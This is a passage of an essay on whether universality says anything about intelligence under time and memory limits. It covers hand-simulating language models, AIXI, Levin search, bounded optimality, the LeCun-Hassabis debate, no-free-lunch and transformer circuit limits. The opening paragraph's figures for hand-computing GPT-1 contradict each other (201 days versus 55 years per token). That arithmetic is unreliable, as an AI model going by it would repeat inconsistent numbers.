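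Between these extremes is GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018, whose parameters fill 80 printed volumes. weights.press' *The Chinese Room* gives complete instructions for running it by hand with a calculator. It estimates that one token requires 116 million operations and would take about 201 days at five seconds per operation, working eight hours a day. But at that pace a person completes 5,760 operations a day, so one token would take about 20,100 days, or 55 years. The paper's estimate of eleven years for a twenty-word reply is also too low by a factor of 100, and the reply would take about 1,100 years.

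### Slips and votes

A person carrying out 140 billion operations will certainly make mistakes, since even a single division in a carefully prepared booklet can go wrong. If we assume one slip in every thousand operations, though real rates depend on the task and on how tired the person is, they would make 140 million slips per token. Someone a thousand times more careful would still make 140,000.

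Many of these slips would do no harm. Each result in a language model is a sum of thousands of products, so an error in the last decimal place usually has a negligible effect. Engineers routinely round the parameters quite coarsely to save memory. A misplaced decimal point is more dangerous because it could produce the wrong token, which would then become part of the input for every later token.

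The standard remedy is to do each operation several times and take the majority answer. With three attempts, the majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. At one slip per thousand attempts, that happens at most about three times in a million, which still leaves about 420,000 wrong results per token. Five attempts reduce this to about 1,400, and seven to about five. With nine attempts, the expected number is below 0.02, so the chance of a token with no wrong results is better than 98 per cent.

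The person can skip the rest of the nine attempts as soon as five answers agree, which nearly always happens after the first five. Making the result reliable therefore takes about five times as long, or 220,000 years instead of 44,000. The number of attempts needed grows slowly as computations get longer, since each extra pair cuts the errors by a factor of almost 300.

This assumes that the votes are always counted correctly. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann dealt with the harder case, in which the parts that count the votes are as unreliable as the rest. He showed that a machine can still compute reliably if it carries every signal on many lines at once and repeatedly restores the majority value, provided that each part fails rarely enough. Both methods depend on errors being independent. Voting can't correct the error if nine clerks work from the same misprinted page, or if one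 clerk who learned that seven eights are 54 does the sum nine times.

Errors are therefore not what stops a person from imitating a large model, because removing them takes little extra work compared with the overhead of the imitation itself.

### Shortcuts

An obvious objection is that nobody would do it this way, because people who want to know what a machine would answer look for a quicker method and often find one. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) describe a child multiplying 771 by 81. She multiplies 771 by 1, then multiplies 771 by 8 and puts a zero on the end, and adds the two results to get 62,451. This is quicker than adding up 81 copies of 771. She can do it partly because she has memorized products such as seven times eight, so she can recall them instead of computing them.

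Stored results save time but use memory, and the memory soon runs out. A table of all products of two numbers below a thousand has a million entries, and one for ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰. Better shortcuts come from structure in the problem. To add up the whole numbers from one to a million, a person can pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on. Each of the 500,000 pairs adds up to 1,000,001, so a single multiplication replaces about a million additions.

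People can overlook such structure for decades. Nondeterministic machines, for example, are imaginary machines that choose between two options at each step and succeed if any sequence of choices would succeed. The obvious way to imitate *t* steps is to try all 2ᵗ sequences. For decades, nobody knew whether there was a substantially better way. Then AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic found a faster algorithm for a central problem in logic, and Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, used it to reduce the exponent from *t* to about *t*/√(log *t*). They cut the machine's run into short stretches, list the ways its heads could move from one block of tape to another between stretches, and write down the logical conditions that connect the stretches in each case. The new algorithm then checks whether all the conditions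 can hold together.

For a million steps, √(log *t*) is about 4.5, so the exponent falls from a million to roughly 220,000, and the constant factor may cancel out even that reduction. The theorem is important but doesn't help in practice. It does show that decades of failing to find a shortcut are only weak evidence that none exists.

Strassle and Subercaseaux also explain why their shortcut depends on looking inside the machine. If the machine can consult a black box that gives random answers, no such saving is possible, because the answers have no structure to exploit and one has to try nearly everything. A person who can see only a program's inputs and outputs is in a similar position.

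Some computations have no large shortcut. A method that could predict the result of every *T*-step computation in far fewer than *T* steps would contradict the time hierarchy theorem, so any large shortcut works only for certain programs. Dividing the work among many computers doesn't always help much either. Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is as hard to divide up as any problem that a single computer can solve in polynomial time. If most computer scientists are right about parallel computing, even a vast number of computers working together couldn't predict the row of cells dramatically faster than by updating it step by step.

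Nobody has proved anything like this for a 70-billion-parameter language model. Smaller models often give similar answers with much less computation, but no known method produces exactly the same outputs with a tiny fraction of the arithmetic. People can, however, answer a prompt without imitating the model. Asked to complete "The capital of France is", a person writes "Paris" in a second or two, without consulting any of the 23 million pages. So the 44,000 years don't measure how much worse people are than the model at using language. Imitation would slow a computer down too. If it did long division by imitating a schoolchild's brain cell by cell, it would be extremely slow at something its own circuits do almost instantly.

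But in both cases the speed comes from a particular method that the person or computer already has. Universality guarantees only that one can imitate the other, however slowly. If people have no fast method for something a machine can do, being able to imitate the machine with pencil and paper gives them no reason to expect to find one.

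## How is intelligence defined when time and memory are limited?

Researchers have proposed some definitions of intelligence based only on the answers an agent gives, and others based also on how long the answers take. A person who took 44,000 years per token to imitate a language model would be exactly as intelligent as the model under the first kind of definition, but would score close to zero under the second. The best-known mathematical definition is of the first kind.

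### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
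- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a maze or a game of chess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Σ adds up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.

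The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for the definition.

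IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it does slightly better than chance in almost every environment. Both programs could run on the same universal computer. So even when time doesn't count, agents in the same computational class can differ greatly in intelligence, because the score depends on which program an agent runs.

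Universality also gives the formula a technical weakness, because K(μ) depends on which universal machine runs the programs. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K(μ). But a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

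Time doesn't affect the score because the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent's turn can last any length of time. Legg and Hutter defend this choice, arguing that a definition doesn't need to mention limits on computing if they are an unavoidable part of reality. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they say it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

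The rat example is a good argument against dividing an agent's achievements by the size of its brain. But a definition can account for time without doing that, by letting the environment keep changing while the agent thinks. A rat that needed a century for each human-level decision would starve before making the first one. If the environment instead pauses until the agent acts, limits on computing don't affect the agent's score, even though they may be unavoidable in reality.

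### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). On each turn, AIXI considers every program *q* that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far, and gives each one the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. It then considers every possible plan *p*, meaning a complete set of instructions for what to do after each possible observation. It picks the plan that maximises

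Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × V(*p*, *q*)

where V(*p*, *q*) is the future reward from following plan *p* if *q* is the true environment. AIXI takes the first action in that plan, observes what happens, and starts again.

No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, some run forever without producing anything, and there is no general way to tell which ones do.

AIXI has unlimited computation, but it isn't omniscient. Hutter imagines an environment where one of two opening moves leads to permanent reward and the other to none, and the agent has no information about which is which. It can't work this out before moving, however much it computes.

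Codebreaking shows the opposite case, where an agent needs little data but a lot of computing time. In the widely used RSA cipher, the public key is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. The key already determines the primes, so AIXI needs to learn very little before it can decrypt a message. A real agent could need longer than its lifetime to find the primes of a large key. Hutter says that separating data efficiency from computing-time efficiency allowed him to build such a simple theory.

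Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, called AIXI*tl*. It considers all programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per decision. Each program has to output an action and an estimate of how much reward will follow. Before it starts, AIXI*tl* searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate. On each turn, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the same limits that has a short enough proof of never overestimating.

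There can be about 2*ˡ* programs of up to *l* bits, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2*ˡ* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, and each program runs for only a millionth of a second, one decision could take 40 million billion years. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, and the number of programs of that length has more than 300 billion digits. Hutter expects the initial search through proofs to take much longer than all the decisions that follow.

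### Optimal up to a constant factor

AIXI*tl*'s exhaustive approach comes from an older tradition. In 1973 Leonid Levin described universal search, a single method for all problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. It runs every possible program at once and checks their outputs. A program of ℓ bits gets 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, so if it can find and check the answer in *T* steps, universal search needs at most about 2^ℓ × *T* steps.

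A simple version lists all programs and divides the steps among them, so nobody needs to know in advance which program is the good one. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, which gives the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that convention Levin's search is as fast as the best possible program for every problem of this type. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long, the length of about 125 characters of text, the factor is roughly 10³⁰¹. So although Levin's search is easy to write, it is too slow to be useful for factoring numbers.

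Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the huge factor to 5. His algorithm spends 10 per cent of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, 10 per cent computing those time limits for the case at hand, and 80 per cent running the most promising program found so far. However, it adds a fixed delay that is also huge and roughly doubles with each extra bit in the shortest proof. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about the convention of ignoring constants, since 10⁴² is also a constant. He notes that people have used Levin's search successfully when they applied it carefully.

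A proof that an algorithm is optimal in this sense, like a proof that a machine is universal, gives very little information about what it can do in a limited time.

### Satisficing and the cost of deliberation

Aaronson opens his essay with Turing's remark that people commonly make the mistake of assuming a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. Economists long made this assumption about buyers and sellers. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed a model of choice for agents with limited time, information and powers of calculation, an approach now known as *bounded rationality*. Such agents *satisfice*, meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it instead of looking for the best one.

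Suppose someone selling a house gets offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000. Waiting for each offer costs £2,000, and rejected buyers don't return. The seller's best policy is to take the first offer of at least £280,000. On average this takes five offers and brings in £290,000, or £280,000 after the cost of waiting. If waiting cost only £500 per offer, the seller should hold out for at least £290,000, and would average £290,000 after the cost of waiting. An agent with lower search costs should set a higher standard, and it gets a better result in the same market.

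Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that satisficing is useful for describing real people and firms but doesn't tell a designer how to build an agent. Researchers could work out the best standard for some problems, as in the house example, but they took the rest of the agent's design as given.

The statistician I. J. Good came closer in 1971 with what he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." A type II chess player examines only the lines of play that are worth the time. But deciding which lines are worth examining also takes time, and it can be harder than the original problem of choosing a move. A player who tried to make that decision perfectly would need to deliberate about how to deliberate, and might run out of time before considering any moves.

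### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by optimising the agent's program in advance, instead of each decision as it comes. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in *L*_M

Here *M* is the machine, including its speed and memory, and *L*_M is the set of all programs that *M* can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average score when program *l* runs on machine *M* in those environments, and "argmax" means the program with the highest such score. Time passes in the environment while the program computes. For example, a chess program loses if its clock runs out before it chooses a move.

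Behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces it, and feasible if some program produces it at the right moment on a particular machine. Perfect chess is computable but not feasible on a PC, where a brute-force program could take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A PC with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, though that number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which. Such a program is called bounded optimal. Some program is certain to meet this standard, but usually none can be perfectly rational.

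Two universal machines with different speeds can have different best programs and different best scores. Russell and Subramanian use an example with three decision procedures, which score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-scoring procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the best score is 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds, so the best score rises to 0.7. On a machine half as fast, only the first procedure finishes in time, so the best score is 0.2, although all three machines could complete the 0.7 procedure if they had enough time.

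Better programs can also improve the score on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian modelled a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, without knowing when that will be. The best sequence of neural networks, which produces a rough answer early and better ones later, did about 7 per cent better than the best single network when letters came at six a minute.

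Memory matters as well as speed. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. When they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, the only equilibrium is for both to betray throughout. But players that are finite-state machines without too many states can reach an essentially cooperative equilibrium, according to a theorem that Abraham Neyman put forward in 1985 and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994. The limit on memory changes which strategy is best and leaves both players better off.

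Finding the exact best program is rarely practical, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine *k* times faster, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine once the environments are complex enough. Like Levin's search, this standard allows for a constant factor, *k*, but Russell and Subramanian would be satisfied only if *k* weren't enormous.

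Sometimes *k* is small. Suppose a program doesn't know its deadline. It can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keep its best answer so far. At each stage, all the runs so far take less than twice as long as the last one alone. So if the deadline is at least a second, a machine four times faster will always have finished a program at least as good as one designed for the true deadline. An engineer can buy a machine four times faster, but not one 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times faster.

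### Ten times faster

The same framework can be used to measure how much speed helps. In their mail-sorting model, Russell and Subramanian assume that a network that runs for *t* seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − *e*^(−0.9*t*). Suppose two sorters run the same program, whose accuracy improves along this curve as it runs, but one sorter is ten times faster. Each correctly sorted letter earns one point.

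With a deadline of one second, the slower sorter has a 59 per cent chance of reading a letter correctly. The faster sorter does as much work in one second as the slower one does in ten, and fails on only about one letter in 8,000. Its payoff is about 0.41 points higher per letter. The table gives the results for other deadlines.

| Deadline | Slower sorter, points per 1,000 letters | Faster sorter | Difference |
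|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 9 | 86 | 77 |
| 0.1 seconds | 86 | 593 | 507 |
| 0.28 seconds | 223 | 920 | 697 |
| 2 seconds | 835 | 1,000 | 165 |
| 5 seconds | 989 | 1,000 | 11 |

The gap between the two sorters' scores is widest when the deadline is about 0.28 seconds. With much shorter deadlines both score low, although the faster one scores nearly ten times as many points. With long deadlines their scores are almost equal. The value of a tenfold speed advantage therefore depends on the deadline, even for the same program doing the same job.

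The size of the gap also depends on what we count. At one second, the faster sorter scores only 1.7 times as many points, but the slower one makes about 3,300 times as many mistakes. If a single misread letter were a disaster, the number of mistakes would matter more. The slower sorter can catch up on this task because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. On a task where neither sorter could reach a maximum score, it might never catch up.

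### Are human biases a good use of limited time?

Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the method, *resource-rational analysis*, in a 2020 review. The researcher specifies a goal, a set of mental operations, and the time and mental effort each one takes, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum described a closely related programme, "computational rationality", in 2015.

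When people estimate a number, they tend to start from an initial guess and adjust it too little, a bias called anchoring. Suppose the guess is off by 100, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. The person loses one point for each unit of final error and five points for the time each adjustment takes. The first adjustment reduces the error by 20, so it's worth making. After seven adjustments the error is about 21, and an eighth would reduce it by only about four. The best strategy is to stop after seven, even though the answer is still biased towards the initial guess.

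If the penalty for time doubles, the best strategy is to stop after four adjustments, which leaves an error of 41. If the penalty for error doubles instead, the best strategy is to make ten adjustments, which leaves an error of 11. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this kind of prediction in two experiments published in 2018. They controlled what participants knew about the quantity they had to estimate, and varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters supplied it.

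Critics object that a theory like this can fit almost anything. If someone refuses to think at all, a researcher can say that thinking carries a large penalty for that person, and any behaviour is optimal if the penalties for every alternative are large enough. This is a serious problem when researchers choose the penalties after seeing the behaviour. The usual reply is to set them beforehand, or to change them and predict how behaviour will change, as in the anchoring experiments. Those results would have counted against the theory if people had ignored the penalty for taking time. But they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the claim that people stop at exactly the right point, and many human errors may not be optimal even when these penalties are counted.

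### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can build it in or produce it through enough practice.

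Chollet's definition counts experience but not computing time. A player who learned chess from a hundred games but thought about each one for a century would still do well by this definition, so it is a useful complement to bounded optimality. As Legg and Hutter point out, universal intelligence also rewards agents for learning quickly from their observations, but it doesn't correct for what the agents knew at the start.

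Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also favour speed of adaptation as a measure. They object that universal intelligence isn't feasible, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the aim of a research programme, but not a good reason to reject the scale, which can be useful even if no system ever reaches the top.

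### What a limited observer can learn

Several papers from 2026 include limits on computing resources in the definition of intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats generality as an average score over a range of tasks within a stated resource budget, and argues that calling a system "general" has no stable meaning without one. Raising the budget can change the score smoothly, hardly at all, or in sudden jumps.

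Another approach, used in *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), is to count the extra bits of guidance a system needs to complete a task. In many tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, any answer that works is acceptable. A system with unlimited computing power could try every possible answer until one passed, so it would need no guidance. On these tasks, the measure can therefore distinguish between systems only if their computing power is limited.

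Limited agents also have a reason to keep the results of their work. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, an environment with a short description can still take a huge amount of computation to predict, and AIXI gains nothing from doing that work once and reusing the results, because its computation is unlimited. For a real agent, having a multiplication table or a proved theorem can make it possible to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss.

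*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to information. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string that looks random. If the key has 256 bits and the string has a million, an observer with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility, then describe the whole string in little more than 256 bits. If cryptographers are right that secure generators exist, an observer with realistic limits will find no pattern, and for them the string contains a million bits of noise.

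Finzi and colleagues separate this noise from the structure that a limited observer can learn, which they call *epiplexity*. Epiplexity is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a computing budget. One can estimate it roughly by training a neural network on the data and adding up how much its error at each stage of training exceeds its final error. They offer it as a measure of what a system learns from data, but warn that it doesn't guarantee the system will do well on any particular new task.

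AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned only from the rules and from games against itself. Because the rules and the learning method are both short, the trained network contains almost no information by classical measures, even though it's large and plays better than any human. Epiplexity is a more sensible measure because it accounts for how computation can produce structure worth learning.

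The amount and kind of structure depend on the observer's computing power. In Conway's Game of Life, an observer with unlimited computing power can predict any future grid by applying the rules cell by cell, and needs no other concepts. A limited observer does better to notice that certain patterns, such as the five-cell "glider", travel across the grid intact, and to predict where they will go.

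## Is human intelligence general, or specialised by the brain's design?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for doing well in every computable environment.

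According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he wrote that, in theory, a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he called human brains and the large models behind current AI "approximate Turing Machines".

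LeCun agreed that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete. But he said the brain is very inefficient at most computational problems, so it does badly at them when time and memory are limited, as in a chess game.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis calls the brain general because of its computational class, while LeCun denies that it is general because of its capability, so each could accept the other's facts. Hassabis can also call the brain general without thinking that AI has caught up with it, and a month later Fortune (2026) reported his view that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually "in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to a comment in the forum thread *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. Another participant describes a reasonable position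 close to LeCun's, which is to object only to the term AGI and prefer "human-level AI", but thinks LeCun usually argues differently.

Changing the term would leave two factual questions open. One is how badly the brain does on problems it didn't evolve to solve, and how far tools can make up for that. The other is whether machines have to be just as specialised. Computability theory doesn't answer either question, because a system can be universal and still be unable to learn. Rule 110, for example, can run a learning program, but someone has to supply it.

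### What the brain is built for

Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues made the case for specialisation at more length in February 2026. They argue that evolution shaped people to be good at what mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. LeCun said at a summit in India that month that people were also terrible at planning routes and solving equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

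These examples show that people fall far short of the best possible performance, but they are weak evidence of specialisation. A perfectly general but slow mind would also lose to a computer at chess. Better evidence would be two about equally complicated tasks, where people do well at one and badly at the other.

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes an example from François Chollet. People are fairly good at finding a short route through all the points in a set by eye. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. A computer can turn one problem into the other by subtracting every distance from a large fixed number, so that the longest route becomes the shortest. But the new distances no longer match the picture, so they don't help a person who relies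 on seeing the route.

LeCun's example, which Yampolskiy also quotes, is about the optic nerve. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Neighbouring fibres mostly carry signals from neighbouring points in the scene, and the visual cortex has local connections that take advantage of this. LeCun imagines cutting the nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed, random way. All the information would still arrive, but he is confident that the cortex would never learn to see as well as it does now, even if the device were inserted in infancy.

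Nobody has done this experiment, but artificial networks show the same effect. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns in small patches of an image, does much worse if the pixels are shuffled the same way in every image. A network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer does equally well either way, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. However, it usually needs far more examples to learn from ordinary pictures. The brain's design does rely on neighbouring points being related, which helps make it good at normal images but bad at shuffled ones.

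An engineer could still help a person with the shuffled nerve. Signals from neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together, so the engineer could work out the original order by measuring which fibres behave alike. A small chip could then put the million signals back in order, using a table of about 2.5 megabytes that lists where each one belongs. This supports Deutsch's view that technology can make up for missing hardware, but it also supports LeCun, since the chip would be doing something the cortex couldn't learn to do.

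Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, correctly, that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. If the optic nerve carries a million on-or-off signals, they can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. A rule that answers "yes" or "no" to each pattern is one function, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can be wired in at most about 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways, a tiny fraction of the number of functions.

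But the same argument applies to every machine. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would have 2^(10⁸⁰) possible states, which is also almost nothing compared with the number of functions. Nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of answers that no one would ever need. Nothing physical is general in this sense, so the count can't show that people are more specialised than machines.

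### No free lunch

Both sides of the argument refer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It is about searching for good solutions. An algorithm picks a point, learns its value, uses what it has learned to pick another point, and never picks the same one twice. For any two such algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any number of picks *m*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

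where *d* is a particular list of *m* values that the algorithm might see, and P is the probability of seeing it when the problem is *f*. The sum covers every possible function *f* from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. Averaged equally over all those problems, then, any two algorithms do equally well by any measure based on the values they find.

Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher can open two of them to find a 1. One searcher opens box 1 and then box 2. Another opens box 3, then box 1 if box 3 held a 0 or box 2 if it held a 1. Across the eight possible arrangements, each searcher sees 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly twice, so each finds a 1 in six of them. No other method could do better, because when every arrangement is equally likely, the boxes already opened give no information about the rest.

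A single regularity is enough to make one method better than another. Suppose that no box contains a smaller number than the box before it. That leaves only four arrangements: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A searcher who starts with box 3 finds a 1 immediately in three of the four, while a searcher who starts with box 1 does so only in 111.

The theorem therefore constrains intelligence much less than its name suggests. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that the tie holds on a smaller set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the points of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. The ordered boxes don't meet this condition, since shuffling 001 can give 100. Nor does the real world, as the shuffled optic nerve shows. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet likewise argues that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, whereas the laws of physics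 make our universe a specialised environment. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that neural networks work well partly because symmetry and local interactions are common in physics. A mind suited to such regularities can be better than another at almost everything people care about.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to make a good argument against definitions of AGI that cover literally every computable task. But they also restate it as a claim about energy, saying that a system that spreads a finite supply over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorem counts the points an algorithm has tried, not the energy or computing time it used. The energy argument also assumes that what a system learns on one task is no use on another, whereas a person who learns to read can use that skill on any number of books.

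An AI that contained many algorithms and chose between them would still be subject to the theorem, contrary to Yampolskiy's suggestion, because the algorithms and the method of choosing would together form a single algorithm. This wouldn't harm the AI in practice, since it would never have to face all possible problems equally often.

### Layers and gates

The way a system is built can greatly change the resources a computation needs, even when it doesn't change what the system can compute. The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose an engineer builds a circuit for parity from AND gates, which output 1 if all their inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if at least one input is. The engineer can also use NOT gates, which flip a bit, but these aren't counted.

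With only two layers of gates, the circuit needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2^(*n*−1) odd patterns of *n* bits, and one OR gate to check whether any pattern matched. A deeper circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each combination takes two AND gates and an OR gate, so the circuit needs only 3(*n* − 1) gates.

| Bits | Gates with two layers | Gates when combining in pairs | Layers when combining in pairs |
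|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 513 | 27 | 8 |
| 20 | about 524,000 | 57 | 10 |
| 50 | about 560 trillion | 147 | 12 |
| 100 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 297 | 14 |

Adding a third or fourth layer reduces the number of gates, but for any fixed number of layers, that number still grows exponentially in some power of *n*. Johan Håstad showed this in 1986 with nearly exact bounds. Nobody could build the shallow design for 100-bit inputs, even though it computes the same function as the other design.

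Deep learning gets its name from networks with many layers, which LeCun has long defended on practical grounds. In IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he said that a two-layer network fed directly with pixels couldn't recognise objects with any accuracy unless it was impractically large.

Language models have a similar limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at once. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers in one pass, storing its numbers with limited precision, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates can compute if the gates can also check whether at least half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can compute parity with about one of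 these gates per bit, so the number of gates needed depends on their type as well as on the number of layers.

Other tasks probably lie outside TC⁰, though this rests on an unproved conjecture. One is tracking five cups through a long series of swaps to say where each ends up. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap only has to work out one swap per pass. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a slightly idealised transformer can track the cups if it can write a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of its input. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

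How much this matters in practice depends on the task's *serial depth*, the number of steps that must happen one after another. A thousand swaps can be combined in pairs in about ten rounds, like the bits in the parity circuit, so a network with 80 layers has enough layers in principle, even if training doesn't find that method. The theorem takes effect only as the series gets longer while the network stays the same. A fixed number of layers would be a much tighter limit for predicting Rule 110, where few people expect such a shortcut.

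Each written step is another chance to make a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a basic flaw of models that produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens in a row are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to a clerk who makes occasional mistakes. It assumes that nobody corrects them, but models can reread their work or pass it to a proof checker. The long machine-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 would be almost impossible if errors accumulated this way.

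### Working memory and chess

People also rely on written steps because they can keep very little in mind at once. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded that working memory, which holds the information someone is currently using, has room for about four items. The Gemini model from the universality proof could take in a million tokens or more. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a model can overlook tokens it has taken in, but a person who needs a fifth or sixth item often has to stop and look it up.

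Chollet lists multiplying two ten-digit numbers among the tasks that human minds aren't adapted for. The calculation involves 100 single-digit products. Almost no one can do it in their head, but a careful person with paper can do it in several minutes.

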